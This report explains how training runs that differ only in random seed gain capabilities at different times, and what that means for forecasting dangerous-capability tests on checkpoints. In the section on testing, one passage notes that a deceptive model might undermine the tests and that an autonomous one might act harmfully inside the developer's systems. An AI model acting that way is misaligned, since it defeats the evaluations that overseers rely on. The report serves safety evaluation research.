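# Run-to-run variation in when AI capabilities emerge, and what it means for testing checkpoints

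## What a checkpoint test is asked to predict

AI developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it, and they test some of them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Each test gives evidence about one checkpoint, but developers would also like to use it to predict whether the model will soon gain an ability it lacks, and when the next model will gain it. This is difficult because two models trained identically, apart from some random choices, can gain the same skill at different times. Sometimes one gains it and the other never does. Researchers disagree about how common this is in large models, what causes it, and how much it weakens a forecast from one model's checkpoints.

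### How a training run works

A language model is a program plus a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how the program predicts what comes next in a text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. At each training step, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every point in a batch of text, and the training software compares the predictions with the real text and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run is the whole process from starting weights to finished model, under a fixed recipe. The recipe is everything the developer sets, including the data, the architecture, the size of the model and the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step).

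This long stretch of text prediction is called pretraining. After it comes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Many of the abilities people use a model for come from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science problems and code. The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, which is how badly the model predicts text. The loss can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but as Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The later stages have also become more important. Pretraining took 90 to 99% of training computation when officials drafted the EU's AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues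 undermining compute based AI policies*, but developers now get large gains from the later stages. So a checkpoint from the last days of pretraining can still be far from the finished model in ability.

The random choices come from a seed, a starting number from which the computer calculates a sequence of "random" numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In a training run, the seed mainly determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Developers choose the seed arbitrarily, and changing it does not change the recipe.

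### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that would make severe harm more likely. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among the large AI developers, focuses mainly on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Developers' policies set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards, and the tests help developers decide whether a model has reached one.

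One example is a cyber test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one set of weights but have different levels of safeguards. The model gets 50 categories of crash in Firefox 147, all from bugs that Mozilla has since fixed. It works in a closed environment that contains the browser's JavaScript engine but lacks some of the browser's defences. It has to turn a crash into a working attack that reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which JavaScript alone does not permit. An attempt scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for control of one of the processor's registers, and 1 for a full exploit. In 250 attempts, five per category, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 full exploits, compared with 221 for the earlier Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5.

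Emergence time here means the first point in a run at which a capability passes a stated level on a stated test. The Firefox results show how much it can depend on the level chosen. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 reached at least register control in 87.2% and 90.0% of attempts, but achieved full exploits in 52.4% and 88.4%. If these had been two checkpoints of one run, a tester counting register control or better would have seen almost no change between them, while a tester counting only full exploits would have seen a large increase. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic left Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers because the higher one requires fully autonomous operations with novel means of attack.

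Scores also depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools or fine-tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A low score may therefore reflect either a weak model or weak elicitation. For several of its biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. On another hacking test, a simple prompt to keep trying whenever the model stopped early raised its average from 11.80 to 12.61 capability flags out of 16. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit on the compute an agent may use during a test changes its measured capability.

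For some dangers, a developer can wait until a model is nearly finished before testing it. People with few resources generally can't misuse a model until it is widely available, so a test shortly before release may be soon enough. Other dangers arise earlier. The Frontier Model Forum explains that an autonomous model might take harmful actions inside the developer's own systems, a deceptive one might undermine the tests, and a capable adversary might steal the weights during training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* accordingly requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, regardless of release plans.

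Developers have acted on such evidence. Early signs in the training of Claude Mythos Preview led Anthropic to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use the model widely in February 2026. That August, OpenAI judged that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of that judgment and partly because of a separate security incident (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

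Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. If someone extends that trend forward, they are also using the checkpoint tests as a forecast.

### Emergence across sizes and emergence over time

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) brought the word "emergence" into this debate in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, using it for any ability that small models lack and large ones have. They concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small models. On a test of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. Performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (weights). Google's LaMDA models did not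 make the same jump until about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data, for instance, can make it appear at a smaller size, and that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress.

Better methods also achieve more with the same computation, so raw counts of operations are hard to compare across years. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training computation by a factor for improvements in algorithms, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calls *A* in its model. If new methods reach the old result with a third of the operations, *A* is 3, and a run of 10²⁴ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁴. Some developers have spaced their tests by effective compute.

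Each point in the 2022 plots is a separate model, and the horizontal axis is scale. A jump from one size to the next doesn't show when the larger model acquired the skill during training. Checkpoints lie along a different axis, the progress of a single training run.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked along both. They used Pythia, a family of small language models with saved checkpoints from many runs: five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten seeds at each size, and 154 checkpoints per run, most of them 1,000 steps apart. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already occurred earlier in the prompt. For a prompt *x* with correct next token *y*\*, they defined the point of emergence as the smallest step *t* at which

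arg max over *y* of *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) = *y*\*,

where *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to token *y* after *t* steps. In words, it is the first moment at which the model's top guess is right.

Across model sizes, the result resembled the picture from 2022. Some seeds never learned the task at the smaller sizes, while all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. During training, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. This jump came at different steps for different seeds of the same size, and earlier on average in larger models. These models are tiny by current standards, and the score rests on one prompt with one right answer, a much simpler task than breaking into a browser. But the experiment shows that runs of the same recipe can differ in whether and when they learn a task.

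Grokking is an extreme case of late arrival within a run, in which a model generalises to new cases long after it has memorised its training examples. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small network on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97 (arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96) and held back the rest. The network got nearly all of its training equations right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to reach the same accuracy on the unseen half. Somebody who tested it on unseen equations at step 10,000 would have found no sign of generalisation, and could not have predicted it from the training score, which was already close to perfect. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces the effect with addition. Researchers disagree about whether large language models ever behave like this.

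### Three questions for one test

A tester with a checkpoint in hand may want to know any of three things:

1. Does this checkpoint have the capability now?
2. Will this run gain the capability before the next test?
3. Will the next run, perhaps of a larger model, gain it at the same point?

Seed variation matters little when testers want to know what a checkpoint can do now, because the seed's effect is already in the weights they are testing. Errors come instead from poor elicitation or from a test that is a poor proxy for the real danger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testers may also learn little from a benchmark if the model has not yet been fine-tuned. Results also vary by chance, since a model can succeed at one attempt and fail at the next. Repeated attempts average out this variation, but they don't show what a model trained with another seed would have done.

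The rest of the run is harder. Imagine that a developer could train one recipe ten times, and that two of the runs gained some skill before step 40,000, three gained it between steps 40,000 and 50,000, three gained it later and two never did. (The figures are invented.) Now take a checkpoint at step 40,000 that lacks the skill. It belongs with the eight runs that lacked it at that point, and three of those eight gained it by step 50,000, so its chance of doing so before a test at 50,000 is 3/8, or about 38%. In general, if *F*(*t*) is the share of runs that have the skill by step *t*, and the next test comes Δ steps later, the chance is

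[*F*(*t* + Δ) − *F*(*t*)] / [1 − *F*(*t*)].

Developers don't train a frontier model ten times to find *F*, but they do have the current run, whose seed is already fixed. If they can tell from the scores so far, or from changes inside the model, how close this run is to acquiring the skill, the spread among other runs matters much less. It is far from certain that they can. The Frontier Model Forum considers extrapolating a model's final capabilities from early snapshots still "challenging".

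Seed variation most reduces the accuracy of forecasts about the next run, which has a new seed and no checkpoints to examine. Suppose that emergence times vary independently between runs with a standard deviation of σ, excluding runs that never gain the skill. A developer who expects the next run to match the last one will typically be off by √2 × σ, even with an identical recipe, because both runs vary randomly and their variances add (σ² + σ² = 2σ²). If σ is 5,000 steps, the typical error is about 7,100 steps. Using the average of many past runs instead would reduce the error towards σ, but not below it.

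In practice the next recipe is never identical. If a larger model gains a skill 10,000 steps sooner than its predecessor did, the gap mixes the effect of size with the luck of two seeds, and one run of each cannot separate them. The error may also lean in the unsafe direction. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned their tasks in fewer steps on average, so a developer who carries the old date over to a bigger model would tend to expect the skill too late. (Each step of a larger model costs more computation, so fewer steps need not mean less computing.)

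Researchers hold five competing views on how much of this matters for real tests. Some think the sudden jumps are largely metric artifacts, caused by how testers score an ability, and that a finer measure would show steady progress that anyone could extrapolate. Others think the jumps are real and their timing is random, so one run is a single draw from a wide distribution. A third group holds that runs of the same recipe mostly repeat each other, at least in large models and on broad skills, which would make the last run a fair guide to the next. A fourth group looks inside the model for precursors, measurable changes that come before a capability appears and would give a warning specific to each run. A fifth group thinks developers don't need to forecast if they test often enough and set the alarm a safety margin below the dangerous level, because they then only need to keep measuring what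 the present checkpoint can do.

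## The view that sudden jumps come from the way ability is measured

Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. A model that gets 28 of 30 steps right scores zero, the same as a model that gets none right, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. Researchers who regard sudden jumps as metric artifacts think most of the jumps arise this way.

### How smooth progress can produce a sudden jump

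Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, set out the argument in reply to claims of emergence such as those of Wei and colleagues. It begins with scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and that relate a model's loss to its size, data or computation. The loss generally falls smoothly. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters has a loss of (*N*/*c*)ᵅ on each token of the correct answer, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability that it gets a token right is then

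*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)ᵅ),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If an answer has *L* tokens and the test demands all of them, the chance of passing is about *p*ᴸ.

The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of a single run. Here are four invented ones, with answers 30 tokens long:

| Checkpoint | Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right |
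|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| B | 90% | 3 | 4% |
| C | 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| D | 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

A tester who counts only perfect answers sees almost none at A and B and then a steep climb, while one who counts wrong tokens sees steady progress from the start and can use it to forecast. The error rate per token halved from A to B and again from B to C, so one more halving would bring *p* to 97.5% and the share of perfect answers to 47%. However, a small error in forecasting *p* produces a larger error in the forecast share of perfect answers. If the tester expects 95% and the truth is 94% or 96%, the share will be 16% or 29% instead of 21%. The formula also treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. When errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are perfect than *p*ᴸ predicts.

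Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, scores on four- or five-digit answers showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more sums entirely right than chance would explain.

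Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a public collection of about 220 tasks. In an earlier hand-made list of emergent abilities on these tasks, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics. Exact String Match gives a point only if the whole output matches the target, and Multiple Choice Grade gives one only if the model's most probable option is correct. The 92% is not conclusive by itself, because most jumps would appear under a metric that most tasks use, whatever their cause. But BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and at least 34 of its 39 preferred metrics showed no emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues also took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth.

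Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They knew of no reports of sudden jumps in image models, so they trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply at a certain size. Image classifiers showed a similar jump when they had to label every image in a sequence correctly to score a point.

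These experiments show that an all-or-nothing score can jump without a jump in ability, but not that every jump arises this way. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was blunter in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and blamed the mirage entirely on the choice of metric.

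### Measuring very low success rates

A score of zero can also come from too few attempts. If a model's true success rate is *q*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/*n*.

A model that fails 100 times in 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of 3%. That may matter a great deal if an attacker can keep trying, because a 3% success rate gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Checkpoint A in the table would score zero on a 100-question test 88% of the time. A tester would need about 2,400 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

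*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring very low success rates. PassUntil samples answers to a question until *r* of them pass, where *r* is usually 1 or 2, and estimates the success rate as *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of answers sampled. Hu and colleagues capped *K* at around 100,000. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 tries, and the rate rose steadily with model size.

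To forecast from these tiny rates, Hu and colleagues used nearly the same formula as Schaeffer and colleagues. If the score is *p*ᴸ, then log(−log(score)) plotted against log *N* is a straight line. They fitted such lines to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and extended them to a model with 2.4 billion. Their best method fitted each problem separately and used the loss on reference answers to help with the hardest ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, which achieved 5.990%. A single line through the average scores predicted 6.55%.

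The HumanEval forecast was the most accurate of four. On Emoji Movie, a task that others had cited as an example of emergence, the same method predicted 0.31%, about a fifth higher than the 0.26% the model achieved. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

PassUntil works only where blind guessing almost never succeeds. On a question with four options, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which hides the small gains the method is meant to detect. PassUntil also requires an automatic check that a tester can run thousands of times, which is easy for short programs and much harder for a hacking task that takes hours.

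A related method addresses harmful replies that are rare on any one query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of such a reply for each query in a sample, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to forecast the worst case among unseen queries. Checkpoint testers face a similar problem because a model may fail every question in a test but succeed on one the test left out.

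### Loss as a better clock

Loss may be a better measure to plot ability against than training steps or parameters. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used it in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Checkpoints with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever the size of the model. The scores of 28 smaller models, trained on varying amounts of data, fell largely on the same curves. A tester who could forecast the loss could therefore use these curves to estimate the score.

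On four of the 12 sets, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Two of these sets, MMLU and C-Eval, contain exam questions, and the other two contain school maths problems from GSM8K, in English and in Chinese translation. Du and colleagues describe an ability that follows this pattern as zero above a threshold loss η and as a smooth function of the loss below it.

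If testers know the threshold η, they can forecast when the ability will appear by forecasting when the loss will reach η. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by examining models that had already passed it, so their method can't find the threshold for a dangerous ability that no model has yet.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of training progress. It depends on the training text and how that text is divided into tokens, so a threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to a model trained on other data. It also doesn't reflect what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Because Du and colleagues trained each combination of size and data only once, their curves can't show how much two runs with different seeds would differ at the same loss. Researchers still rely on the correspondence between loss and capability. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume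 that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if their pretraining data are the same.

### Forecasting scores on particular tests

A model's score on a multiple-choice test may not rise smoothly even when the probability it gives to the right answer does. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the options, as the scoring requires. It fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

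Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how probability is spread across the wrong options. If a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 40% and the other 60% splits evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If a single wrong option gets 50%, the model answers incorrectly. To forecast the score, a tester must predict how probability will move among the wrong options on each question, and these movements don't cancel out in the average. The Brier score, one of the remedies from 2023, also depends on the wrong options and did little to restore predictability.

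Later forecasts have had mixed success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. Scores on the CommonsenseQA test followed a clean trend in one study and changed direction in another, though the studies shared several training corpora.

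Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had better results. They predicted accuracy directly from training computation, with the formula

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ,

where *Q* is the accuracy (rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero), *C* is the computation, and *A* and α are positive constants for each benchmark. This is the *p*ᴸ formula again, with computation in place of model size. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

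But Krajewski and colleagues left out of the fit any run that scored less than five points above guessing, because such low scores varied too much. So their success was in modeling how fast an ability improves once it has appeared. A developer watching for a dangerous capability most needs to know when it will first appear, and the excluded runs are the ones relevant to that question.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used actual checkpoints from the Pythia family, trained with less compute, to predict how often its largest model, with 12 billion parameters, would solve GSM8K problems. Predictions based on compute became reliable once the fit included checkpoints trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute (about a thirtieth when the model had 10,000 attempts at each problem). A run in progress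 easily meets this condition, since a checkpoint halfway through has already used half the final compute.

They also tried a finer measure, the probability that the model gives to a written reference solution. Its relationship to the solving rate was very stable, and checkpoints trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target were enough to establish it. But the resulting predictions were only about as accurate as those based on compute. To use the relationship for a future model, a tester would also first have to forecast the probability of the reference solution.

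Better methods may still improve such forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes some failures to averaging, because a single loss figure doesn't show which tokens the model is getting better at predicting. It instead uses a neural network that takes in the losses on individual tokens, and this predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than the usual logistic curves. Tuning the small models more thoroughly can also help. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each small model size, they couldn't find a usable scaling law even for loss, but with 256 they found an accurate one. They caution that extrapolation still compounds small errors, and that well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity in task scores.

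### Jumps that survive a finer measure

Continuous measures don't always remove the jumps, which suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option, and this measure also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that it can improve without the model knowing any more about the questions. If the correct answers are evenly distributed, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, though neither knows anything about the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth LaMDA curves from 2023 had the same flaw, and that only the largest model beat chance on those tasks, though this depends on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalised the scores.

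Hu and colleagues found another kind of exception when they gave their models eight tasks that involve picking up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success rates rose faster with model size than the straight line implies, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the curve. The number of steps in a task can't explain the acceleration, since they prove that a chain of steps, each improving along a straight line, would make growth slow down. They suggest that larger models contain several mechanisms for the same task and that a stronger one eventually takes over, but they call their test of this idea superficial.

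The sharp rises in Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia runs also suggest that the metric alone doesn't create sudden jumps, since they appeared in the probability of a single token, not in a score that requires a long answer to be entirely right. Runs with different seeds can even split into two separate groups on a continuous measure, which is important evidence that chance decides when a capability appears.

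The best reply is that these measures are still too coarse. A probability that rises from one in a billion to one in a million looks flat on an ordinary plot, but a logarithmic measure would show the thousandfold growth. The 2024 results support this, since the log probability of the right answer followed computation most closely. Even if the outputs show no change, there may be early signs inside the network.

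Du and colleagues reply that, on multiple-choice tests, the right option can become more probable simply because the model has learned what plausible answers look like, which makes the wrong options more probable too. In earlier work they cite, the probabilities of the right and wrong options separated only near the end of training. The easiest measure to forecast may therefore reveal little about whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. In other tests, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. An attack on a browser may fail because of one wrong token, so a tester who knows that most of the tokens are right still has to work out when the attack will succeed.

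Smooth progress also doesn't mean that two runs will reach a given level together. The 2023 experiments compared models of different sizes, not different seeds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two runs of the same recipe have error rates of 5% and 6% per token at step 40,000, and that both rates halve every 10,000 steps. To get half of all 30-token answers entirely right, a run needs an error rate of about 2.3%. One run gets there around step 51,300 and the other around step 53,900. A tester who measured the error rates at step 40,000 could forecast when each run would get there, but couldn't make the same forecast for a run that hasn't started.

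## The view that chance decides when a capability appears

Studies of how ability grows with model size usually train one model at each size, which is enough if runs of the same recipe differ only slightly. Researchers who think chance decides when a capability appears believe that, for some skills, one run can gain the skill while another with a different seed doesn't. If so, the checkpoints of a single run can't show how other runs would have turned out.

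Single runs are common mainly because training is expensive. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a study of how models learn from other models, used one seed for every configuration, citing cost as the main reason. It adds that scaling studies normally do the same, and cites a 2020 estimate that a new seed changes a model's loss by only about 0.02 nats, or a 2% difference in the typical probability of the right token. But a skill may matter for only a tiny fraction of the training text, so two runs can have almost the same loss even if only one of them has the skill.

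### Runs that split into two groups

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to see how widely runs differ. They used 200 seeds at each model size for an addition task and 250 for a counting task. The 2026 version of the paper is titled *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

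In the addition task, the model wrote the digits of the answer in reverse order, and labels marked which digits belonged together, both of which make long sums easier to learn. It trained on sums of up to 35 digits and was tested on sums of 40. In the counting task, the model received two numbers and wrote out every whole number from the first to the second. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and was tested on sequences of 60. To pass either test, the model needed a procedure that worked on longer problems than it had seen in training.

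At many sizes, the addition models' accuracy was bimodal, with one group of runs scoring very high and another very low. As the models became wider or deeper, the share of successful runs (those above 20% accuracy) generally rose gradually, as did their average accuracy. But the most common score jumped from low to high at the size where successes began to outnumber failures.

If π is the share of successful runs, and *s* and *f* are the average scores of successful and failing runs, the average over all runs is

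π*s* + (1 − π)*f*,

which rises smoothly as π rises. A single run can't show this, because its own score is close to either *s* or *f*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five successive model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single switch from failure to success. The switch is most likely to fall between the second and third sizes or between the third and fourth, with about a 20% chance for each. Two researchers could easily report different thresholds for the same skill, and neither would see that the success rate rose by 20 percentage points with each increase in size.

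In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the counting task jumped suddenly as the models grew with one random seed, but rose almost in a straight line with another, though the data and settings were the same. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights at different model sizes, so each point on a curve was a separate random draw.

Models still had to reach a minimum size to succeed. None of the smallest addition models did, and a group of successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. In the counting task, one-layer models of every width were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all failed at length 60. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a skill can seem out of reach in a typical run at a size where a lucky run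 would gain it. If 5% of runs gain a dangerous skill and 20 developers each train one such model, the chance that at least one model gains it is 64%.

Larger models also weren't always more likely to succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer counting models, average accuracy fell over a range of sizes before it rose again. Fewer runs succeeded in that range, although the successful ones kept improving as the models widened.

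A failed run in these experiments may only have been slow. The counting runs lasted at most 10,000 steps and the addition runs at most 30,000. By then the models had stopped improving on their training data, but small networks can start to generalise long after that, which is known as grokking.

### Language models and grammar

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would have cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained it further on mixtures of English news and multiple-choice questions. They did this with 80 different reinitialisations for each mixture and tested the resulting models on MMLU.

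When questions made up 5% of the mixture, accuracy was near 0%. At 10%, the seeds formed two clusters. Above 20%, every seed scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. A larger Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, reinitialised 20 times per mixture, also produced two clusters.

A score near 0% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that these models weren't giving valid answers. Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden gains on MMLU to models learning the required answer format rather than the subjects. The two clusters may therefore differ in whether the runs had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. If so, testers could probably remove the difference with a little fine-tuning, since a larger share of questions in the training mixture brought every seed up to chance.

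Partial reinitialisation is also an imperfect substitute for fresh training runs. All 80 copies inherited most of their weights from the same pretraining run, so the experiment measured how much one model's recovery from the same damage varies. Fresh runs might vary more, because they would differ in every layer, or less, because the experiment randomised the last layers of a finished model and retrained it on a narrow mixture, which no developer does.

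A grammar experiment avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch on artificial English, with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so the question form of "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" begins with "Does". A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, so the question begins with "Doesn't". Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The only hints came from other sentences that the models had to repeat, some of which had structures favouring the correct rule and others the simple one. The test used statements on which the rules disagree, so a model scored 100% if it always followed the correct rule and 0% if it always followed the simple one.

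When 10% of the repeated sentences favoured the correct rule, some seeds scored 0% and others scored between 80% and 100%. Some runs still learned the wrong rule when all of those sentences favoured the correct one. The average score rose from near 0% to 80% at the 10% mixture, so the odds of success can change quickly too.

The split was wider among larger models. When 90% of the sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more systematic, but they didn't all learn the same rule. Most scored 100%, while a few scored 0%. Testers face a different problem here than with late learning, because further training may do little to change a run that has settled on another workable rule.

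Since exact-match scoring can create jumps by itself, Zhao and colleagues checked whether it had also created the two groups. They measured the loss on the correct answers. For the synthetic tasks, they also used the lowest probability that a model gave to any correct token in a sequence, because one wrong token makes a whole sum wrong but barely changes the average over its tokens. The groups remained, although the failing group was more spread out on the counting task. On MMLU, the loss also showed clusters among the models with 5% questions that were not visible in accuracy.

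To test whether such clusters could have arisen by chance in sampling, they used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from the nearest one with a single peak. The test gave *p* < 0.001, meaning that a single-peaked distribution would produce a departure that large in fewer than one in a thousand samples. The training loss of the same kind of model formed one smooth peak across 80 seeds, so the split seems to occur in particular skills and not in training as a whole.

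### From whether to when

Zhao and colleagues mostly compared models at the end of training. Baherwani and colleagues used the saved Pythia checkpoints to estimate when each run gained a skill. If the final checkpoint's top guess was right, they ran a binary search over the earlier ones, testing the middle checkpoint and halving the range each time. This takes about eight tests per run instead of 154. It works only if a model keeps a skill once it has it, which they confirmed. Their estimate was the midpoint between the last checkpoint that failed and the first that succeeded, which is accurate to within 500 steps for most of a 143,000-step run.

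On the repetition task, the runs that never succeeded all used models with 14, 31 or 70 million parameters. But ten successes out of ten at the two larger sizes don't prove that every run would succeed, because ten runs would all succeed about 5% of the time even if the true success rate were 74%.

The same pattern appeared on three other short tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier ("atten-" followed by "tion"), continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people named in a sentence was receiving something. Larger models again learned earlier on average. The last task was harder, and even at around 124 million parameters most seeds often lacked the skill.

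These results suggest that success rates in the earlier experiments may have risen with model size because larger models learn sooner, so more of them have the skill by the time training stops. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of runs that had a skill at the end of training for many model sizes, while Baherwani and colleagues tracked that share throughout training. A run that never gained a skill might have done so with more training, though the grammar experiment shows that other runs may have learned something else instead.

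*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion essay to the Pythia study, describes one sharp jump in a run with 410 million parameters, where the probability of the right token rose from near zero to about 0.6 within a very short interval. The essay also points out that Pythia runs of the same size had similar training losses but very different skills. This is evidence against the assumption of Lourie, Cho and colleagues that equal loss on the same data means equal capabilities. It also limits how well loss can indicate when a capability will appear, at least for narrow skills in small models.

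### Why a skill can take so long to appear

The proposed cause lies in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, then passes on information from each in proportion to its weight. This division, called the head's attention pattern, is roughly uniform at the start of training. A pattern is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens.

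Many skills need sparse attention patterns. To continue a repeated sequence of numbers, for instance, a model can use one attention head that attends to the previous token and another that finds the matching place earlier in the text and copies what came next. Baherwani and colleagues found heads of both kinds in a Pythia model that had learned the task, and the model needed both. Until the second head works, the first helps little on this task, so training provides little signal to strengthen it.

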